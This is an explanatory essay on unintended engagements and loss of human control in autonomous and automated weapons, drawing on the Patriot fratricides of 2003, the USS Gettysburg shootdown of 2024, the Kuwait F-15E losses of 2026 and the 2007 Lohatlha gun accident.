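# Unintended engagements and loss of control in military robots, and why one state's safeguards do not bind others

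## What losing control of a weapon means

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The most familiar examples shoot down missiles aimed at ships and bases, and armed forces have used them since the 1980s. The people who build, command and regulate these weapons worry about two kinds of failure. One is an unintended engagement, in which the weapon hits something its operators did not mean to hit. The other is a loss of control, in which the people responsible for the weapon can no longer direct or stop it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Much of that discussion concerns law and morality. The narrower question of safety is how these failures happen and how much harm they do before somebody can intervene.

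### Who picks the target

Most writers start from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a policy directive that defines a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Engaging a target means attacking it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific target groups, that a person has selected. The directive's 2023 replacement, also titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, kept almost the same definition, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days.

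*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a quick test for autonomy based on the order of events. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon finds a target after a person activates it. The test does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was autonomous but very simple by present standards. It was anchored in deep water, where it listened for submarines and released a torpedo at any whose sound matched its instructions.

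Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on how long and how widely it can search for targets. The American HARM missile and the Harpy, a loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles while it searches), both home in on radar signals and could use the same sensor and targeting software. The HARM is semi-autonomous because it flies for only about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to fire it at a known or likely radar for it to be useful. The Harpy is autonomous because it can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dive into whatever enemy radar it detects, so its operators need to know only roughly where radars might be.

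Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that the standard definition covers everything from landmines to missile interceptors. They also point out that a safety rule for weapons that "can" select and attack targets, read strictly, does not apply to a weapon that has broken down and can no longer do so. They propose adding the words "if properly functioning", so that a weapon is classified by its design and a fault does not exempt it from the rules. An expert group in Geneva agreed in 2026 on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that largely follows the American one.

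### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe the operator's role in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A human in the loop must approve each attack before it happens. A human on the loop can watch and veto, but the weapon goes ahead unless someone stops it. A human out of the loop can neither watch nor intervene. Weapons with a human in the loop are called semi-autonomous, and those with a human on the loop or out of it are called autonomous.

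The US C-RAM, a gun system that destroys rockets and mortar shells over bases, keeps a human in the loop. Its radars track the incoming round, its computer aims the gun and blocks fire near friendly aircraft, and an operator confirms the target and presses a button. The Army's Patriot air defence system and the Navy's Aegis both have modes with the human on the loop, because a large raid would include more missiles than operators could approve one by one.

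In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb by its onboard camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. Nine seconds later, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the episode to separate three jobs the crew was doing at once: guiding the weapon, judging whether the target was worth the harm, and acting as a fail-safe who could stop the attack if the facts turned out to be different. Software can take over the guiding, but the judgement and the fail-safe are harder to replace.

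A human on the loop may have very little control if events move fast. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic, where a passenger who isn't paying attention has a steering wheel and brake within reach but no real control. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 describes an expected move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a step from in the loop to on it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true for now, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future.

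### Command and control

Command and control means the people, procedures and communications through which an armed force directs its units and weapons, and the operator at the console is only the last part of it. *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, from the US Air Force's Air University, defines command as the lawful authority to assign missions to subordinates, and control as the direction that a commander then gives them. A general can therefore keep command of a drone unit, in the sense of being answerable for it, after losing all control of a drone.

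Armies differ in how much they delegate. Some centralise command, so that only a few people have the right to decide. Others use mission command, which NATO has adopted as its general philosophy, where commanders state the purpose and the limits and leave the method to subordinates. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that people should increasingly command capable robots this way, because those who demand constant control assume that the machines are crude and that the commander micromanages them.

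The analogy is imperfect because mission command depends on subordinates who understand what the commander wants and can tell when an order no longer serves it. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly troops will suspect an enemy trick. Scharre argues that current weapons lack this flexibility, so any limits the commander wants must be set before launch, through the software or the choice of where and when to launch.

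### Four ways to lose control

The US defines an unintended engagement broadly, as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the unit's orders and the commander's intent allow. It also includes fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces.

"Loss of control" is a looser term. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared its uses across industries and found that in defence it can mean an adversary gaining control of a weapon, while in aviation it can mean a remote pilot being unable to command an aircraft. For military robots, it makes sense to include both meanings and use the term for any case in which the responsible people can no longer direct or stop the weapon.

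Unintended engagements and loss of control can each happen without the other. A gunner with perfect control of a gun can shoot the wrong person, while a drone that ignores every command may run out of fuel over an empty sea. Even a drone that never fires can do military damage. Scharre, crediting the arms-control researcher John Borrie, likens an armed machine that has stopped obeying to a mad guard dog, since friendly troops have to stay away from it.

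The 2012 directive lists many causes of failure. Some come from the weapon and its users: human error, failures in the interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, software coding errors and degraded communications. Enemies can cause others through cyber attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys and other countermeasures. The directive also includes unanticipated situations on the battlefield. These causes lead to loss of control in four main ways.

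**The weapon works as designed but misjudges.** Nothing has broken, so no warning light comes on. Decoys and unforeseen surroundings cause this kind of error. The problem is acute with neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. Scharre describes an experiment in which image classifiers that were normally about as good as people at recognising objects identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other things, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. People would rarely make that mistake, so they would have trouble predicting it. Putting a human in the loop helps only if that person checks the machine's output, and automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on that output, can make approval a formality.

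**The weapon malfunctions.** Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lower rate would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most are presumably harmless, but some are not. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computer systems shut down. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

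Engineers call it a lost link when the radio connection between an uncrewed craft and its operator fails, through jamming, distance or water. What the craft does next depends on a choice somebody made earlier. A *fail-safe* craft attacks only targets that people had already approved, and does not use lethal force to defend itself. A *fail-dangerous* craft also attacks only approved targets, but may use limited lethal force in self-defence. A *fail-deadly* craft attacks new targets that nobody has approved. A lost link can therefore be harmless, or it can turn a supervised weapon into one with the human out of the loop just when the enemy is interfering with it.

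**Someone else takes over.** An enemy may break into the weapon's software, feed it false data, or learn its behaviour well enough to provoke the response they want, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. In 2015 two hackers showed that they could remotely take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. Scharre thinks cutting the radio link is a poor defence, because malicious software can still get in during maintenance and the owner could not regain control after launch.

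Real failures combine these types. For instance, a weapon that receives a spoofed signal can work exactly as its designers intended while acting on false information from an enemy.

### The damage before anyone steps in

Scharre argues that comparing the risk of different weapons requires considering both the probability of a failure and its consequences. For autonomous weapons, the consequences depend heavily on how long the failure lasts. He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing weapon could do before a person can take corrective action. It grows with the power of the warhead, the rate of fire, the ammunition aboard, the distance the weapon can cover and the delay before someone stops it.

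Suppose a launcher begins to classify friendly aircraft as missiles and fires at them once a minute. If its crew notices and shuts it down after two minutes, it will have made two wrong attacks.

Suppose an army sends out 500 drones, each with a single warhead. All run the same software, which has a fault that causes a mistaken attack under a particular condition, such as when a drone encounters a certain kind of civilian vehicle in low sun. If a tenth of the drones meet that condition, they will make 50 mistaken attacks, one each, because they all share the fault and nobody can recall them.

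If the faulty condition arises in only one operation in a thousand and causes fifty wrong attacks, the drones average 0.05 wrong attacks per operation. Five hundred human pilots, each flying one sortie per operation and independently making a fatal mistake once in ten thousand sorties, would have the same average. But the pilots' mistakes would come one at a time, in about one operation in twenty, and commanders could investigate after the first. The drones would make fifty mistakes at once, possibly after hundreds of operations without an incident. Scharre similarly argues that people are idiosyncratic, and that thousands of them are very unlikely to make precisely the same error in the same way at once.

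A weapon with a good test record can still make many mistakes in a large campaign. If it behaves correctly in 99.99 per cent of encounters with friendly forces, it would make 200 mistakes over two million encounters.

The US military has acted on reasoning of this kind at least once. After the 1991 Gulf War it developed LOCAAS, a small munition that could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy what it found. The tests succeeded, but according to CNAS, defence leaders refused to field it because they judged the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially if the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let operators step in, but it would have added cost, and an enemy could have attacked it.

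A serious objection to all this is that people are bad at choosing targets. CNAS reports an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and human operators made most of those misidentifications. The paper concludes that better software could reduce such errors. That may well be right, but the Afghan figures can't establish it, because where people choose the targets, they will make most of the mistakes, however well machines would have performed. The objection also doesn't quite answer Scharre, who accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control but worries about what happens when it does fail. For some tasks, such as stopping a mass missile attack on a ship, waiting for a person would mean losing the ship. By the time Scharre wrote, at least 30 countries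 had defences with a supervised autonomous mode, usually with a crew close enough to disable the weapon by hand.

### Can good organisations prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his theory of normal accidents that nobody can prevent every failure in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a *complex* system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one failure sets off the next, leaving people little time to work out what is happening. When a system has both properties, small faults will eventually combine into a large accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable over a long enough time, even if they are rare.

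The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a worker had left a valve in their water line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed the valve's position. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. Pressure kept rising, so a relief valve opened as designed, but then it stuck open, and the light that should have revealed this also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one, while a third of the water in the core escaped. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

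Scharre applies Perrow's theory to weapons. Having a human approve each attack loosens the coupling, because that person can stop a failure in one engagement from being repeated in the next, much as an automatic halt in trading interrupts a stock market crash. Without that approval, a weapon can repeat one error until its ammunition is gone. The problem is worse in war than in Perrow's own cases, because everybody at a power station wants it to run safely, whereas an army's enemy is looking for the combination of events that will make its weapons fail.

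The opposing view comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attribute this record to training and to the habits of constantly considering what might fail and being ready to learn from near misses. The US submarine service is the best military example. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After the loss of the USS *Thresher* in 1963, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme that checks design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003, when an admiral described the results to Congress, the Navy had lost one more submarine, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

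Forty years without losing a certified submarine is strong evidence that discipline can delay an "inevitable" accident for a very long time. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because the figures exclude combat, where an enemy is trying to cause the failure. Other institutions with every reason to be careful have done worse. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, NASA's engineers put the chance of a fatal failure at about 1 in 100 and its managers at about 1 in 100,000. The second shuttle loss came fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were nearer the truth. In 2007, a US Air Force bomber carried six nuclear weapons across the country without its crew knowing they were aboard. Armed forces guard nuclear weapons more closely than anything else they own. Small armed drones will probably get less care, since each one looks much less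 dangerous.

SUBSAFE was also limited because it applied only to American submarines. Soviet and Russian submarines continued to have accidents at a far higher rate, and Scharre considers it effectively impossible to impose the same rigour on autonomous weapons across many countries. A state can test its weapons, train its crews and decide what its drones do when the link breaks. It can also offer an assurance, meaning a statement or rule that its weapons will stay under human command, together with any supporting evidence. But even a state that keeps its own weapons under control cannot vouch for those of its rivals, the clients it sells to, or an armed group that has bought or copied the same machine.

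## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, Iraq 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three people aboard. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In one case, a battery mistook a British Tornado bomber for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In the other, Patriot crews thought they were attacking a ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. Both times, people at the consoles could have prevented the launch, so the cases are a hard test of how much protection a human on the loop gives.

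### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van in which two people run the engagement. The radar follows each object and records its movement as a track, which software then classifies as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software compared an object's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. One of those characteristics was the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which the battery sends a coded radio challenge and a transponder on a friendly aircraft automatically sends a coded reply. A friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed gives no reply, just like an enemy missile.

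The crew then had to work out who the object belonged to and whether their rules allowed them to attack it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that how much the crew had to do depended on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode gives the crew very few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way.

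Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely, and when the Army fielded it in 1984 the guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles came in too fast for people to handle each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. Hawley thinks the Army came home with far too much confidence in the automatic mode, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning about it. Twelve years later, one of the lead specialists in the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

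### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The ground crew had checked its IFF before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches on the way home. But the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown.

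As the pilot began his descent, at about 18,000 feet, the Tornado's flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent a challenge in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, and got no reply. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their rules allowed them to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. They fired, and the Patriot missile killed both airmen instantly.

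The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It is less clear whether they could have waited, because the board put the decision time at about a minute and Hawley puts it at under ten seconds. A crew could query a track over the radio in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds.

The Patriot's programmers had written criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The software had not malfunctioned, but the board considered that the programmers should have matched the criteria to the threat from Iraq. In an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) points out that the battery was relying on a single source of identification, which failed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US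 investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and found no negligence.

The case also shows that one country's precautions can do little about an ally's weapon. The Tornado returned at the published heights and speeds, but whoever wrote them had not allowed for the Patriots' positions or range. After the accident, the head of the RAF's Strike Command could call for a cockpit warning for every IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off, but he had no such power over the Patriot's criteria. The British board could only send the Americans its report and ask liaison officers to follow up.

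### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They told batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. A battery could still detect and classify a target, but could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Accounts differ on what the radars detected. A news report in the AI Incident Database, based on the summary US Central Command released in 2004, says a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and the air defence coordination centre then marked its path as a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* says two batteries reported a missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars created a track where there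 was no object.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting had kept them from firing, so the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, uses its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker locked on to White's jet. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

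The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but it contributed to the second accident. Under the rule, a routine instruction had the effect of permission to fire, because the system was in a mode that required no further approval. Hawley classes both shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. Hawley calls this hindsight, and his argument is persuasive. The people in the command post would have had reason to abort only if they doubted the target, and they believed an Iraqi missile was on its way.

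### Trust without question

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. In reviewing the friendly losses, the panel found three faults. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships were too weak to combine what each detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic and crews were trained to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq never mounted one.

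In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), starts with what he calls undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the other tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. A series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the faults and nobody covered them in the crews' training. Testers assumed, without checking, that operators would compensate.

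The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and inexperienced people often filled the key positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" a weapon for crews with so little training.

Hawley's diagnosis is automation bias, which leads people to monitor less carefully and to accept the machine's advice without thinking about it. He puts little of the blame on the operators, and the Tornado case supports him, because the bias was more the Army's than that of the two people in the van. They saw a missile symbol and an unanswered challenge, and had almost no contrary evidence. Their reliance on the software was unwarranted given its test record, but nobody had told them about that record.

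There is also some evidence that crews trusted the system less than this account suggests. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, saw its crew face spurious targets that the software had labelled as ballistic missiles. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, the operators wondered whether the computer was generating targets that did not exist. So at least some crews had learned to doubt the labels, apparently from experience in the field.

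### Eleven engagements, 41,000 sorties

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, making 18 per cent of them fratricides. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500 flights, or 0.005 per cent. Pilots would care most about the lower figure, which is their risk on each flight, but commanders deciding whether to let a battery fire need the higher one, which is the chance that the target is friendly.

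The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. When the base rate, the proportion of tracks that are hostile, is this low, even a very small error rate produces many mistakes compared with the number of real targets.

Let *p* be the chance that a Patriot wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft on any one sortie, and assume that Patriots attack all nine real missiles. Over 41,000 sorties, the expected number of wrong attacks is 41,000 × *p*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^41,000. Wrong attacks make up 41,000*p* / (41,000*p* + 9) of all engagements.

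| Wrong attacks per friendly sortie | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one | Fratricides as a share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | nearly 100% | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 98% | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (as in 2003) | 2 | 86% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 34% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.041 | 4% | 0.5% |

Patriot would have had to be about 40 times more reliable to keep the chance of shooting down any friendly aircraft below one in twenty.

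Patriot's automatic mode was meant for a war with heavy missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of a handful, and the batteries had engaged them all, the two fratricides would have been 0.2 per cent of engagements, even with the same machine and crews. This is why the board could call a largely automatic protocol right for heavy attacks but a poor match for Iraq.

These calculations are rough. The Arms Control Association counts another 14 Iraqi missiles that Patriots did not engage, some of them out of range, but including them only lowers the ratio to about 1,800 to one. A sortie is also a crude unit, since one flight might pass several of the 60 or so Patriot units in the theatre and another might pass none. The board thought that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the number was two million, the system made one fatal mistake per million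 observations. Two accidents are also too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely, and are statistically compatible with anything from about one in 6,000 sorties to one in 170,000.

A more serious weakness is that the formula treats sorties as independent. The Tornado's transponder was probably not responding for the whole flight, so every Patriot that challenged it would have received no reply. Suppose a second check misses one friendly aircraft in a hundred, independently of the first. Adding it would cut the 2003 rate from one in 20,500 to about one in two million. But an operator who looks at the same track and the same failed IFF is not an independent check. To provide one, the operator needs other information, such as a flight plan, a report from a radar aircraft or a radio call, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had very little of that. The board also recommended safe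 return corridors, which give a battery some information about an aircraft even if its transponder has failed.

### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get authorisation, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, which he puts down to luck.

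The Army then wrote a major software upgrade to fix faults that had surfaced in Iraq, and proposed a Fire Coordination Center, a larger battalion-level team modelled on the command centre of an Aegis cruiser. In a 2006 test, dropped tracks and broken network connections like those of 2003 were still frequent, and so were simulated fratricides. Crews had completed their training without reaching the required standard, so the test could not be a fair trial of the new arrangement. The Army's request to release the software nonetheless mostly ignored the problems with human performance.

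By 2017 Hawley reported some progress. The Army had accepted that the system is not always right, which he thinks may be the most important change. It had also added oversight of firing decisions, and trainees practised on cases like those of 2003 and learned how to question a classification. But courses were not substantially longer, operators still moved on before they became proficient, and similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley has made the same argument since 1992 and may be inclined to see it confirmed, but the repeated test failures are harder to explain by his outlook.

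In his later paper, Hawley also warns about official assurances. For roughly 20 years, systems such as Patriot had operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Developers and commanders would say they met it when all they had was "a warm body" at the console. Hawley's rule is that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

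### The Red Sea, December 2024

Friendly fire can happen even when people, rather than an automatic system, control the launch. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew ejected and survived. The other passed a plane's length or two behind a second aircraft. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the ship had also targeted a third.

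According to the published evidence, the Gettysburg's Aegis combat system did not launch anything on its own. The investigators treated the attack as the captain's decision, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes them calling that decision "neither responsible nor prudent". The equipment contributed by providing bad information. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the cruise and sometimes displayed outdated signals. Link 16, the network that ships and jets use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

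The crew's mistakes compounded the IFF malfunction. The watch changed while the jets were returning, and the new team did not know about the malfunction, The Washington Times (2025) reports. People aboard the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Somebody tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the team mistook the first for one of the anti-ship missiles that Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing. An airman radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the battle watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had sailed with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strikes.

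*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Station HYPO's commentary on the case, adds that a strike group under air attack is supposed to shoot at anything it has not positively identified as friendly, and that IFF is usually the last check. Under such a rule, an IFF fault is enough to make a returning pilot a target. The fault was probably in the aircraft in 2003, but in 2024 it was in the ship and put every returning aircraft at risk.

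The Defense Science Board had wanted more operator control over Patriot. On the Gettysburg, a captain made the decision with a room full of people to advise him, and the ship still shot down the jet. Something close to automation bias contributed, since investigators blamed a "false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were functioning. People can rely too much on a display even when the machine neither recommends an action nor fires on its own.

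Blaming only the crew would be just as misleading. The Navy's press statement, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group, and does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis. Press accounts say that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses "relieved" for an ordinary handover to his successor, so the word alone does not show that he was dismissed.

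### Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew ejected safely. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake. Many people took that to mean a ground-based missile system. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* drew a lesson about AI from the incident.

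A different account soon appeared in the Wall Street Journal. Three people familiar with the initial findings told the newspaper that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets, according to Rogoway (2026) in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. Rogoway could not confirm this, but thought the damage and the survival of every crew member were consistent with small missiles fired from behind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites its own sources for the Kuwaiti aircraft's role. The loss of the jets is not in dispute, and Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly fire.

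The pilot's reason for firing is much less clear. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) calls the failure to identify the F-15Es the most important gap in the story. Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace, and one strike had killed six Americans. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, investigators were examining IFF, radio interference and whether the Kuwaitis knew the Americans' routes. Video shows the F/A-18 close to one of the F-15Es. In TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, a former F/A-18 pilot said he had no idea how anyone could make this mistake unless a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft.

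If the reports are right, no automatic firing mode was involved, yet one person apparently made the same mistake three times in a row, which makes the error worse in that respect than either of Patriot's. The Gettysburg's crew also attacked two jets and targeted a third. Someone who has misread a situation will keep misreading it until new information arrives. This weakens Scharre's case for human control, which rests partly on the claim that people make different mistakes at different times, whereas identical machines repeat the same one. His argument still holds in a narrower form, because nothing suggests that other Kuwaiti pilots were making the same error that morning, while a fault in shared software could have affected every aircraft that ran it.

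Early reports of such incidents deserve caution, whether they blame friendly or enemy fire. When an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026, US investigators considered friendly fire as a possible cause. Iran's armed forces said another F-16 had shot it down. But The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter* notes that a semi-official Iranian news agency credited the Iranian army with downing the jet.

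An ally's weapon hit the F-15Es, as one had hit the Tornado. American rules on human control apply only to American weapons, so even stricter rules would not have protected the six airmen from a Kuwaiti pilot. An arrangement between the two forces might have helped, such as shared flight routes, IFF that worked on both sides and a controller whom both could reach.

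## Machines that fired or moved without a command

The Patriots in Iraq fired at aircraft that software or crews had misidentified, but military machines also sometimes fire, move or stop without a command. This happened with a South African anti-aircraft gun in 2007, an American robot helicopter in 2010, a Russian combat drone in 2024 and American drone boats in 2025. The gun and the helicopter could not choose targets. The boats could steer themselves, and the failures in their tests were in navigation. Only the Russian drone may have been built to attack on its own, and there is no evidence that it ever did. These cases are therefore better evidence about how people lose control of a machine and what they can do to get it back than about how well autonomous weapons tell one target from another.

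### The gun at Lohatlha

On the morning of 12 October 2007, a South African air defence regiment began a live-fire exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. Eight Oerlikon 35 mm guns, each with two barrels and a crew of four, stood in a line 20 metres apart, facing ground targets up to two kilometres away. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung left until it pointed along the line of guns, and one barrel fired a burst of 15 to 20 shells, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

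Accounts of the burst differ. An early press report, IOL's *9 killed in army horror*, described an officer trying and failing to stop the gun as it fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines. Lekota's written statement put the burst at under a second. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quoted him as saying an eighth of a second, which can't be right, because one barrel would have had to fire at least 120 shells a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reported eight shells in two seconds. If any of the shorter versions is roughly correct, the burst ended before anyone could have reached a switch.

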